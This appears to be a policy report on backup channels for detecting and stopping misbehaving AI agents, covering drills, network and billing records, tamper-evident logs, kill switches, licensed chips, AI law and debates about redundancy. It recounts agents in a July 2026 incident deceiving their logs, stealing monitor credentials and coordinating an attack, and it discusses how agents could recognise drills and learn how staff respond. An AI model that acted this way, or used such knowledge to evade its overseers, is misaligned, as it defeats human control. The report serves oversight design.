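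Fransen and colleagues (2017) ran a stronger test by randomly assigning 24 Dutch maternity units to either a day of simulated emergencies or no extra training. The trained units had about as many complications overall as the others, but fewer injuries to babies from shoulder dystocia. This suggests drills help most when staff practice a specific procedure for a specific emergency. Stopping an agent and confirming that it has stopped could be such a procedure. Deciding whether an agent's strange behavior is dangerous is a much less well-defined task, so drills might improve it less.

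### What AI developers rehearse

In July 2025, Somani and colleagues recommended that AI developers write clear protocols for escalating a loss of control and test them in regular exercises. Most tests that developers have since described check equipment rather than people.

After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI said it was adding automated probes that regularly test its security controls, along with decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them. It is also building tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses in its research systems, and plans to make this testing continuous. These checks could run often enough to keep T very short, but the testing models may overlook the same weaknesses as the monitoring models. OpenAI's published incident response plan doesn't mention rehearsing it.

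Anthropic's study of permission prompts was close to a proof test of people, since it planted a dangerous command to see who would refuse it. A developer could test its own on-call staff the same way, although the study's participants were product users rather than people responsible for responding to emergencies.

CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents in 2024, in which government and company experts talked through how they would respond. It used the exercises to write a playbook, which it published in January 2025. A tabletop exercise can reveal that two teams each expect the other to make a decision, but not whether the stop command works. No leading developer appears to have published the results of a live drill in which it blinded its own monitors and timed its staff's response.

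A more demanding proposal would require chemical plants to prove they can run for 72 hours without AI. Some plants already let AI adjust their equipment, but their emergency shutdown systems don't depend on it. Even so, operators who rely on AI to choose settings and sort alarms may no longer be able to run the plant safely by themselves. The plant would measure how long operators take to stabilize the process manually, perhaps with a target of 30 minutes, and how many errors they make. When the AI was turned back on, it would at first only give advice, while operators stayed in control and compared that advice with their own decisions.

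The 72 hours and 30 minutes are suggestions, and no plant seems to have published results from such a drill. Running a plant by hand could be dangerous if operators are badly out of practice, so it would make sense to start in a simulator. A company that relies mainly on AI monitors to review its AI agents could try a smaller version by having people supervise a few low-risk agents for a day without those monitors.

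### A drill for a blinded monitor

One useful drill would be to cut off the primary monitor's data without warning staff and see how they respond. The organizers could run a simple script in a closed test system, in place of a real agent, to imitate an agent copying files it shouldn't. The monitor would stop receiving data from the script, but its screen would still show that nothing was wrong. The fallback, such as a network traffic meter, would keep working.

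The organizers would record four times:

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | Monitor goes blind and copying begins | Someone reports a problem |
| Time to switch | Someone reports a problem | Staff are relying on the fallback |
| Time to stop | Staff are relying on the fallback | Someone sends the stop command |
| Time to verify | Someone sends the stop command | A separate source confirms that every copy has stopped |

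Recording the times separately shows what to fix. If staff take an hour to notice a problem, they may need a better alarm, but if they take an hour to stop the program, they may lack the right permissions. On July 19, OpenAI's agents read the stored secrets less than three hours after the first alert, so a team that took two and a half hours in total during a drill would barely have been fast enough.

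Verification should include a copy of the program that isn't on the list staff normally use, like the version of a research model that OpenAI overlooked. Afterwards, the organizers would restore the monitor, and someone other than the person who disconnected it would send a known signal through it to check that it worked. Staff would also practice restarting the program, including getting the required approval.

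Drills are mainly useful for finding faults to fix, since a few drills can't show that staff are reliable. Even if staff succeed in all of ten drills, their true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that they fail less than one time in ten, the rate HSE assumes for plant operators, would take 29 successes in a row. At four drills a year, that would take more than seven years, by which time most of the staff and equipment would have changed.

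### Hazards of testing

Tests can cause the accidents they are meant to prevent. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. The command that took Facebook offline was meant to measure the network's capacity, and the tool that should have blocked it failed because of a bug. A test scenario also caused NORAD's false alarm in 1979.

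Some tests damage the equipment. Cutting a drillpipe can wear out the blades of a blowout preventer, so the drilling industry doesn't routinely test whether the blades can cut one. An AI developer can usually stop a test agent without damaging anything, but abruptly stopping every agent that customers use would be expensive and might corrupt their work. The developer could instead test the full command on a small, separate group of agents, then check that the same command would reach the rest.

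Disabling a monitor for a drill can also leave real agents unwatched. The organizers should disconnect only the feed from the test program, or have a few people watch a second feed during the drill. They also need a way to call off the drill if a real emergency begins. Staff shouldn't know when a drill will start, but any message that leaves the test system should say clearly that it is a test. In Hawaii's 2018 false missile alert, the drill recording was ambiguous and the live alert was in the same menu as the test.

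### Could an AI system learn the drill?

An AI system that could recognize drills might behave well during them and badly at other times. It could recognize a drill from a calendar, messages between staff, or accounts of earlier drills in its training data. If agents shared a message board, as in the July incident, one that recognized a drill could alert hundreds of others.

An agent could also learn from drills how staff respond, including which signals they check first and how long they take. This may be more serious, because the agent could use the information in a real attack even if it never saw another drill. Developers should keep drill plans and results where agents can't read them, and leave them out of training data.

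The scripted program in the drill above can't recognize a test or change its behavior, which avoids part of the problem. It is good enough for measuring how staff respond, but it can't show what a real agent would do if its monitor failed. To find that out, a developer would have to blind the monitor on a real agent in a closed system and secretly record what the agent did. The result would be reassuring only if the agent believed the failure was real, which is the doubt METR raised about Anthropic's monitoring tests.

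Secret recording might also deter misbehavior. If an agent can't tell a real monitoring failure from a drill, it has to allow that someone may still be watching. This would work only on an agent that cares about being caught, and only while the drills remain convincing.

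## Which fallback channels can a deployed AI system have?

A company that runs an AI agent can already watch it through network, power and billing records, and can stop it by revoking its credentials, blocking its connections, shutting down its programs or cutting the power. Chips that stop running unless their license is renewed would be another way to stop it, but they are still mostly a proposal. Many of these channels belong to someone other than the team running the agent, which makes them more independent of the primary channel but often slower to use.

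### Levels, owners and actions

In a November 2026 analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches for AI systems by level, owner and action. The levels run from the chips and buildings the system needs to the software and networks it acts through. The owner at each level is whoever has the technical means to shut the system down, which may not be the company that built the AI. A cloud provider, for example, can switch off servers without knowing anything about the model on them.

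Actions at the same level can be narrow or broad, and broader ones interrupt more harmless work. For example, a network team can block one internet address for an hour or disconnect many, and data center staff can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

The right fallback channel depends on the incident. If a criminal misuses a model that a company sells to the public, the company can block that customer's account or internet address. If an agent escapes from a test environment without its developer's knowledge, the developer may need several broad interventions at once and help from several owners.

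How far the agent has spread also matters. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial", since someone can just unplug a cable. Vermeer thinks that a worldwide cutoff would be almost impossible, but that local action could have been enough for the incidents so far.

### Sensing channels outside the agent's reach

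Some fallback sensing channels should not depend on an AI model reading another model's text, because such a monitor can miss the same attack every time. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in every run and caught only eight every time.

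The channels in the table all exist today, though companies mostly use them for security, maintenance or accounting. None of them interrupts the agent's work. Their main drawbacks are the storage and staff time they require and some loss of privacy.

| Channel | What it shows | Who holds it | Usual delay | What it may share with the primary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network records | Which machines the agent contacted, and how much data moved | Network team or cloud provider | Minutes | Cloud account, company network |
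| Power readings | How hard the servers are working | Data center operator | Seconds to minutes | Data center |
| Bills and usage records | Which paid services someone used, and how much | Suppliers and finance staff | Hours to a month | Cloud provider |
| Tamper-evident log | Whether anyone changed the record afterwards | Whoever keeps the check values | Until someone checks | The software that writes the log |
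| Reports from people | Effects that nobody thought to measure | Staff, customers and victims | Minutes to months | Staff may use the same screens; outsiders share very little |

Network records usually leave out the content of messages. Amazon's cloud, for example, summarizes traffic in ten-minute windows by default. These records are enough to show that an agent with no permission to use the internet has contacted an outside server, even if the agent's own log shows nothing wrong. They are less useful for an agent that browses the web all day, because an illicit encrypted connection looks like the ordinary ones.

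Power readings are cruder still. An Nvidia server with eight H100 chips can draw about 10 kilowatts when busy and much less when idle, so a reading could show that a supposedly stopped server is still working, but not whether the work is harmful. Most businesses also rent their models from a supplier, so the models run in someone else's building and the businesses never see the power readings.

Billing records can reveal activity that nobody was looking for. In 1986, the totals from two accounting programs at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California differed by 75 cents, and managers asked the astronomer Clifford Stoll to find out why. As Stoll describes in *The Cuckoo's Egg*, someone had used nine seconds of computer time without paying. Stoll's investigation eventually led to a hacker in West Germany who was selling information to the KGB.

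The laboratory noticed such a small sum because two separate programs were keeping the same accounts. A company that looks only at its total bill would probably miss a much larger one. An unauthorized agent that costs $10 an hour adds about $7,300 a month, which is less than 1% of a million-dollar monthly cloud bill and could pass for normal variation. Matching each charge to the person who requested it would expose the agent much sooner.

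### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible by linking each entry to the one before it. The software calculates a short check value, called a hash, from the new entry and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. But an intruder who controls the machine could recalculate every hash from entry 500 onwards so that the log looks consistent. The company therefore needs to send the latest hash somewhere the intruder can't reach. If it does so every ten minutes, an intruder can secretly rewrite only the entries made since the last copy.

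The outside copy can be low-tech. In the 1990s a company called Surety began printing a hash of its customers' records in the *New York Times* every week. To alter an old record without detection, a forger would have had to change every library's copy of the newspaper.

A tamper-evident log doesn't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. The OpenAI agents that in July displayed one command while running another would have produced false entries with valid hashes. The log also omits any action the software didn't record, so it works best alongside a separate source such as network records.

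### Reports from people

Staff, customers and outsiders may notice harm that no instrument was measuring, but they need to know whom to tell. Hugging Face detected the July attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. A company could send its agents' traffic through published internet addresses and list an emergency contact for those addresses. This would help if an agent had stayed on the company's network, but not if it had moved to a stolen account elsewhere.

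California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The 15-day deadline is too long for a live warning, since the attack on Hugging Face was over in three days.

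The law also protects employees who report certain risks. A panel of experts advising California's governor wants to extend that protection to contractors and former employees, and to cut the 15 days to 48 hours (Johnson, 2026: *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Contractors could be particularly useful as a fallback, because they may see the same problem as employees without depending on the same managers.

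### Ways to stop an agent

The command channels below are in rough order from narrow to broad. All exist except the licensed chips.

| Channel | What it stops | Who holds it | How fast it acts | What it may share with the primary | Damage it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking credentials | Access to accounts, data and money | Login team and outside services | Seconds to over an hour | Login service | Breaks other programs that use the same credentials |
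| Blocking network routes | Contact with other machines | Network team, cloud or internet provider | Seconds to hours | Company network and its administrators | Cuts off other programs, perhaps including monitors |
| Stopping the workload | The running program | Server team or cloud provider | Seconds to minutes | Cloud account | Loses unfinished work and evidence |
| Cutting power | Everything on the circuit | Data center operator | Seconds to hours | Data center staff | Stops other customers' work and may damage data |
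| Licensed chips (proposed) | All computing on the chip | Chipmaker or licensing body | When the current license runs out | Very little | Stops harmless programs too |

Some companies already sell the first of these. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an agent needs. An operator can use it to halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account. MuleSoft says the halt order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, though presumably only on systems that check with the product before granting access.

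Revoking a credential may also take longer than the operator expects. Many login services give a program a temporary token, which other services accept until it expires without checking whether it is still valid. In Microsoft's Entra login service, for example, an ordinary token lasts 60 to 90 minutes by default. An agent could therefore keep its access for over an hour after the operator disables its account, unless the other services check for cancelled tokens. An agent may also have credentials that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's did in July.

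Network blocks have a similar gap. Changing a rule in Amazon's standard cloud firewall may not interrupt connections that are already open, so an agent halfway through copying a database could finish. The operator also has to leave a route open for the agent's log, or the people who ordered the block won't be able to see what the agent is doing.

Stopping a program can fail because other software may restart it. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, which automatically replaces crashed copies of a program. If an engineer kills one copy of an agent, Kubernetes may start another within seconds. To keep the agent stopped, the engineer has to set the number of copies to zero, and should first save a snapshot of the memory if investigators will need it.

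A company that rents its model can also ask the supplier to cut off access to it. The supplier has its own staff, buildings and logins, so it can do this even if an intruder has taken over the customer's systems. The supplier would need to know in advance which of the customer's staff may ask for this, and be reachable at night.

### Cutting the power

Cutting power is the bluntest way to stop an AI system, but data centers have batteries and generators that might keep it running for days without grid power, so someone has to disconnect those too.

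Cutting power to a data center can be hard even when everyone agrees it should be done. In March 2021 a fire destroyed a data center in Strasbourg owned by the French cloud company OVH. The local fire service reported that cutting the electricity took three hours, partly because the site had no master switch.

Shutting down many data centers at once could also disturb the power grid. On July 10, 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led data centers using about 1,500 megawatts to switch to their own backup power almost simultaneously. This left the grid with too much electricity, so its operators had to reduce generation. Nobody lost power, but a government that ordered a much larger shutdown would need to warn grid operators first.

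### Chips that need a license

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security proposed an "operating license" for advanced AI chips. A licensed chip would stop working unless it regularly received permission to continue. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggests that each data center chip could need a message every minute to keep working.

In one possible design, the chip generates a random number and sends it to the licensing body. The body adds a limit on time or computing, signs the result with a secret key and sends it back. A protected part of the chip checks the signature and the random number, so a license can't be reused. When the chip reaches the limit, it stops or slows down until it receives a new license.

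A chip with an expiring permission built into its hardware would stop working unless a licensing body renewed the permission. The licensing body would still have to learn from some other channel when to refuse a renewal. A refusal would stop every program on the chip, including those unrelated to the incident.

According to Axios, versions of the technology already exist, but the Center for a New American Security says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into every chip. Even then, unlicensed chips already in use would keep working for years.

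*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches among several possible data center controls. Another is limiting the connections between chips, which would make it harder to combine thousands of them for one large job. A third, classifying workloads, could let a data center stop a suspicious training run without interrupting other work, such as a hospital's records system. These controls are aimed more at restricting who can develop powerful AI than at quickly stopping a company's misbehaving agent.

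### An illustration: an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers through an outside payment provider, from a bank account reserved for those payments. The table shows an invented plan for this case in the four-tier PACE format that armies use for communications.

| Tier | Channel | Trigger | Holder | Authentication | Shared with the tiers above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
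| Primary | Payment software checks each payment, and a monitor reads the agent's log | Normal running | Accounts team | Company login | – |
| Alternate | Payment provider cancels the agent's credentials | Monitor is silent for 5 minutes, or the bank shows a payment that is missing from the log | On-call security engineer | Separate login with a physical security key | Payment provider, company internet |
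| Contingency | Bank blocks all outgoing payments | Payments continue 10 minutes after the cancellation, or nobody can reach the provider | Bank's fraud desk, at the finance director's request | Bank calls back on a registered number and asks for a code word | Bank's records |
| Emergency | Account runs out of money | Nobody refills it | Treasurer | Two people approve each refill, from an account at a second bank | Bank |

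Comparing the bank's records with the agent's log would reveal a payment that the agent hid from its log, because the bank would still have to send the money and would record it. The comparison wouldn't reveal a payment to a fake supplier if it appeared in both places. To catch that, someone would have to check the supplier's details another way, such as by calling a number from an old contract.

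The engineer should be able to reach the payment provider over a mobile phone, because the alternate tier otherwise depends on the company's internet connection. The contingency tier needs no company computer, but it depends on the finance director, so the bank should have a second name on file.

Whether any of this is fast enough depends on how much money the agent can move and how quickly. If the treasurer puts $200,000 into the account each morning and the agent can send $5,000 every six seconds, it could empty the account in four minutes, before the alternate tier's five-minute trigger. Only the size of the balance would then limit the company's loss. If the bank also capped payments at $20,000 an hour, the company could lose no more than that in the first hour, which should give it enough time to call the bank.

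Whether the company can cancel a payment also depends on the payment type. Transfers over the two US instant-payment networks are final within seconds. Ordinary US bank transfers go out in batches and usually settle the same day or the next business day, so the company may be able to cancel one it notices quickly. An agent that pays routine invoices rarely needs instant transfers.

Most suppliers can wait a day for their money, so the company can stop this agent on weak evidence.

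### When stopping is dangerous

Abruptly stopping a misbehaving agent can be more dangerous than leaving it running if people depend on its work from minute to minute. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated in a 2023 working paper that ransomware attacks on US hospitals killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021. Those attacks often disabled many systems at once, so stopping a single agent should be much less harmful, but hospital staff would still need another way to do its job.

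Electricity grids leave even less time to respond, because supply must match demand from second to second. A control center typically sends new instructions to generators every few seconds. If an AI agent were choosing those instructions and someone cut it off, the generators could hold their last settings while their governors, which work without the control center, corrected small imbalances. This might work for several minutes, but not for an hour on a hot evening when demand is climbing quickly.

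The law scholar Eran Kahana described a kill switch to Hall as a set of actions that can "stop, isolate, and safely degrade" an AI system. For essential services, operators could prepare several reduced modes and use the mildest one that would contain the problem. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Mode | Agent that manages hospital medication | Agent that controls generators |
|---|---|---|
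| Narrow limits | Repeats only orders that a doctor has already approved | Changes each generator's output only slightly |
| Advice only | Suggests orders for a pharmacist to enter | Suggests settings for an operator to send |
| Hold | Existing orders stay in force, and the agent makes no changes | Generators keep their last settings |
| Manual | Staff use a printed list that is updated every hour | Operators telephone the power plants |

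Something other than the agent has to enforce these limits. A hospital's ordering system, for example, could reject any new order from the agent. If staff suspect the agent of deception, it would be safer to skip advice-only mode and go straight to hold or manual, since a tired pharmacist may enter whatever the agent suggests.

A hospital may also lose its AI because the developer's model is shut down. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that such a shutdown could disrupt organizations around the world. A hospital that rents the model might get no warning, so it has to have the printed list ready beforehand, and its manual mode shouldn't rely on that model or another from the same supplier.

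### What the law requires

None of the AI laws and proposals below clearly requires a fallback independent of the primary controls. California's proposals come closest to requiring tests of a stop command.

The EU's AI Act has the most specific rules already in law. Under Article 14, people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". That wording allows the reduced modes a hospital would need. The article also requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies and stay aware of their tendency to trust the system too much.

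Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust and lets developers achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup is optional. Neither article requires the stop button to work separately from the system's normal controls, or requires anyone to test it regularly after the system goes on sale. The Act does require developers to test high-risk systems before selling them, and those tests could include the button.

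Both articles cover only the uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring, or safety components in the supply of electricity and water, so the invoice agent above would probably fall outside them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed compliance deadlines as December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act itself, and August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

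In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on September 18, California's governor told officials to study whether the state should require a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organization verifying on an ongoing basis that it works. This verification would be a form of repeated proof test. But only the tester would have to be independent, and it could approve a stop command that shares a login service with everything else.

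The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that companies develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Johnson adds that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, and that the state could order a shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system.

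Such a power might matter because a company has reasons not to use its own switch. "The incentives are just not aligned," Vermeer told Hall, since a shutdown costs the company money and may help its competitors. Johnson quotes a METR employee who told a state hearing that auditors also feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. The panel suggests that the state might assign auditors itself and revoke the licenses of those who lack independence or expertise.

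California's legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work quickly with legislators on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

Members of Congress have introduced at least three related bills. The AI Kill Switch Act, from July 2026, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. DW reports that its sponsors want the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order a shutdown. The bill was still in committee in mid-September. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on September 15, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents. The AI Emergency Button Act was introduced nine days later. McEachran describes the three bills and mentions no requirement for an independent channel or regular tests, though federal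 standards for agents could add both.

The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Six companies signed an accord on September 29 that includes independent audits and protections against unintended access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31. Reuters gives January 31, 2027, as the deadline for minimum standards on internal controls. Those standards could require separate, regularly tested stop commands, but the accord doesn't bind companies that haven't signed it.

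Such a requirement could be modeled on EOP-008, a US electricity reliability standard. It requires the main grid operators to have primary and backup control capabilities that don't depend on each other. Operators must be able to switch to the backup within two hours of losing the primary. They must also test the switch once a year and run on the backup for at least two hours.

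## Can a fallback channel make oversight weaker?

A fallback can make oversight weaker if people become careless because they know it is there, or if an intruder can use it. An attacker has more reason to target a channel that can restart agents or shut down a whole service than one that can only pause a single agent.

### Sagan's case against more guards

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, US officials rushed to deploy more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure.

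Sagan's first concern was shared failure. A second engine keeps an aircraft flying if the first one stops, but each added engine could also catch fire and bring down the plane. Similarly, an added guard could secretly work for the attackers. Sagan also expected guards to do less when they knew colleagues were on duty, and managers to take on more dangerous work once they felt protected.

Guards are sometimes the threat. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which Sagan later wrote with the nuclear security expert Matthew Bunn, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. This doesn't show that hiring more guards increases theft, because the database omits thefts that guards prevented.

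Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that there were no public data on how strong the effects Sagan described were. To illustrate shirking, Sagan had assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried other assumptions. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming the guards succeed or fail independently.

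| Guards | Each new guard takes 15 points off everyone | Each new guard cuts everyone's effectiveness by 15% | Each new guard cuts everyone's effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, two guards are best and six are useless. Bunn found this implausible because many sites around the world employ large guard forces. Adding guards could also make each one more effective. Some guards at US nuclear plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt outgunned. A larger force might stand and fight.

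In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) built Sagan's three effects into a computer model. Infiltration made security fall as the guard force grew, and shirking made that fall worse. Riskier work did not reduce security by itself, but over a longer period it left the site more exposed to infiltration. Security recovered when managers improved supervision as they hired more guards.

Ghaffarzadegan concluded that shirking alone wastes guards but doesn't reduce security. With the numbers in the conference version of the model, however, adding a few guards would reduce it. Ten guards are enough for the site, but 12 would each work at 70% and do the work of only 8.4. It would take 18 to do better than the original ten. These numbers are assumptions too.

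Shared failure is the best-supported of Sagan's concerns for an AI developer, because AI monitors often miss the same things. But a second monitor with the same blind spots wastes money without making the first one worse. It does harm only if it introduces a new danger, such as credentials that an agent could steal.

A fallback channel might make the people who read a monitoring program's alerts less careful, even though it doesn't make the program itself less thorough. An engineer who knows that a second team is watching may give a transcript less attention. Nobody appears to have measured this effect in AI oversight.

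A fallback can make people overconfident. According to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), officials approved the space shuttle Challenger's fatal cold-weather launch partly because they trusted a backup O-ring, a rubber seal, to hold if the first one failed. The first O-ring's failure caused the backup to fail too. An AI developer could similarly use a new fallback to justify riskier work. If the fallback halves the chance that a harmful run goes unstopped, but the developer triples the number of risky runs, harm increases by 50%.

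### Perrow and the high-reliability school

The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a broader objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that extra warnings and safeguards make a system more complex, which can create new kinds of accident. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core. Perrow thought accidents were inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and whose failures spread quickly.

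In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that did dangerous work with few accidents. Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. They studied the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the US air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts lists built-in redundancy among the features that helped these organizations stay safe, along with continuous training and letting people with expertise make decisions in an emergency.

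*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on an aircraft carrier, where almost everyone who helps to land an aircraft takes part in a constant conversation over several channels, so that someone will notice a mistake. Many officers can also do other jobs in an emergency. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck has a duty to halt operations when necessary, without asking a superior, and faces no penalty for being wrong.

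Dulac and colleagues think the two schools reached different conclusions because they studied different kinds of systems. Air traffic controllers keep planes well apart, and a carrier in peacetime can delay a landing, so people have time to correct a mistake. Redundancy works well in these conditions, but less well where nobody fully understands how the parts interact. Roberts also acknowledges that most researchers in the field start with organizations they already consider reliable. Without a comparison group, they can't tell how much of the safety came from redundancy.

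An agent that writes software is more like a carrier in peacetime, because its work can usually wait. The sailor's power over flights is a good model for a pause command, because it is simple and can only be used to stop them. An agent that controls a power grid is closer to the systems that worried Perrow, because an unexpected stop could cause a new failure. Something similar probably happened to NASA's Mars Polar Lander when its software treated signals from the unfolding landing legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines too early, although the legs and the software had both worked as designed.

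Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he treated redundancy as the only remedy. Engineers can often remove a hazard instead, or separate the parts of a system so that failures don't spread. An agent that never receives bank account credentials can't misuse them, so its operators don't need a fallback to revoke them.

### Triton

Attackers may target a fallback because it is the last protection. In 2017, intruders broke into the emergency shutdown system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they reached it through the plant's other networks. They then installed malicious software, now known as Triton, that gave them complete remote control of the system. The US government blames a Russian state research institute for the attack.

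The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* announced charges against one of the institute's programmers. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators designed Triton to let the plant run dangerously while appearing normal, much as Stuxnet did at Natanz. Nobody has proved these allegations in court.

Bugs in the Triton malware caused several safety controllers to detect an anomaly and automatically shut the plant down, which led investigators to the malware. Prosecutors count two such shutdowns. The fail-safe default protected the plant, but an intruder who only wanted to halt production would have succeeded both times.

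The plant would still have been more dangerous without a safety system, since the intruders wanted to take that protection away. The weakness was that they could reach the safety system from the plant's other networks. The FBI recommends keeping safety systems on isolated networks and in locked cabinets. It also recommends an alarm on operators' screens whenever a controller's physical key is in the position that allows reprogramming. An AI developer could likewise require a physical key to change how its stop command works, and alert a separate team to every change.

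### Who should hold the switch?

People authorized to use a stop command could also misuse it. An angry employee might shut down a service that hospitals rely on, or an official might cut off a company for political reasons. Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) points out that lawmakers want AI kill switches but have not made clear who would use them, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified.

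One safeguard is a two-person rule, which people who handle nuclear weapons routinely follow. Bunn notes that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. But a necessary stop may come too late if one person doesn't answer. Suppose two engineers are on call, each with a 90% chance of answering a page and a 1% chance of misusing the stop command in a given year.

| Rule | Chance that a necessary stop fails | Chance of misuse in a year |
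|---|---|---|
| Either engineer can stop the system | 1% | 2% |
| Both engineers must agree | 19% | 0.01% |

These figures assume that the engineers act independently, but a single forged message might fool both. The number of engineers required should depend on how much damage the command could do. Pausing one coding agent does little damage, so one engineer should be able to do it alone, like the sailor on the flight deck. Shutting down a service with thousands of customers could justify requiring two engineers, with several more available in case one doesn't answer.

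### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Most industrial fallbacks protect against equipment that doesn't adapt to what its overseers do. A stuck valve, for example, doesn't work around an engineer's repair. By contrast, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within about a day of the company repairing its software and resuming its tests.

AI agents can also act faster than people. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions. On July 19, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of stored secrets while responders were still investigating the first alert.

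Bunn argued that one traitor would do much less damage in a force of 20 guards than in a force of five. That doesn't apply to 20 copies of the same model, because whatever leads one copy to misbehave may lead the others to misbehave too. For example, about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

An agent may be able to read the fallback plan too. Human intruders already try to do this. After the August 2017 attack, the Triton group broke back into a file server at the plant to learn how staff had responded. An agent that can search its developer's files might find similar information without breaking in.

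Finally, agents often run on the same infrastructure as their monitors and can sometimes gain access to them. OpenAI's agents, for example, obtained credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had detected them. A chemical reaction can't gain access to its safety system, so computer security is a better guide than valve maintenance to protecting a fallback from an AI agent. However, computer security usually deals with outside attackers rather than the system being supervised.

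### Random faults and deliberate attacks

Failure statistics are useful when failures are accidental. If a monitor crashes at random 1% of the time, an operator can estimate how often it will be down when an agent misbehaves. But an opponent can wait for a crash, cause one, or choose an attack that the monitor always misses. In Anthropic's test of 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring missed some attacks every time. An agent that had found one of these could have kept using it, whatever the average detection rate.

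Bunn makes the same point about nuclear sites. Intelligent attackers may think of a strategy that the designers missed, so sites use "red teams" that pretend to be attackers. The red teams' success rate is evidence only about the attacks they try.

Adding a command channel makes some attacks harder and others easier. Suppose an intruder has an independent 5% chance of taking over each channel that carries stop and restart commands.

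| Command channels | Intruder can block all of them | Intruder can send commands on at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 14% |

With three channels, the intruder is far less likely to prevent a stop but almost three times as likely to be able to forge a command. An operator can get most of the benefit by letting the extra channels carry only pause commands, which usually do less harm if forged. The real chance of blocking all three would probably be higher than the table shows, because an intruder who breaks into one channel may find passwords for the others.

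Running many copies of an AI also changes the calculation. Suppose monitors catch 99% of attempts to break out, and 100 copies each try once, one after another. If operators stop only the copies they catch, the chance that at least one gets out is 63%. If the first alarm pauses every copy, the chance falls to 1%, because the first attempt has to succeed. Pausing every copy would help much less if they all tried at the same moment.

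### Physical limits

A fallback can be harder for a clever opponent to defeat if it depends on something the opponent can't change. Gruetzemacher recommends controls that rest on physical and mathematical limits, such as autonomous machines whose hardware acts only on cryptographically authorized commands. He also recommends a physical way for people to shut down energy infrastructure quickly.

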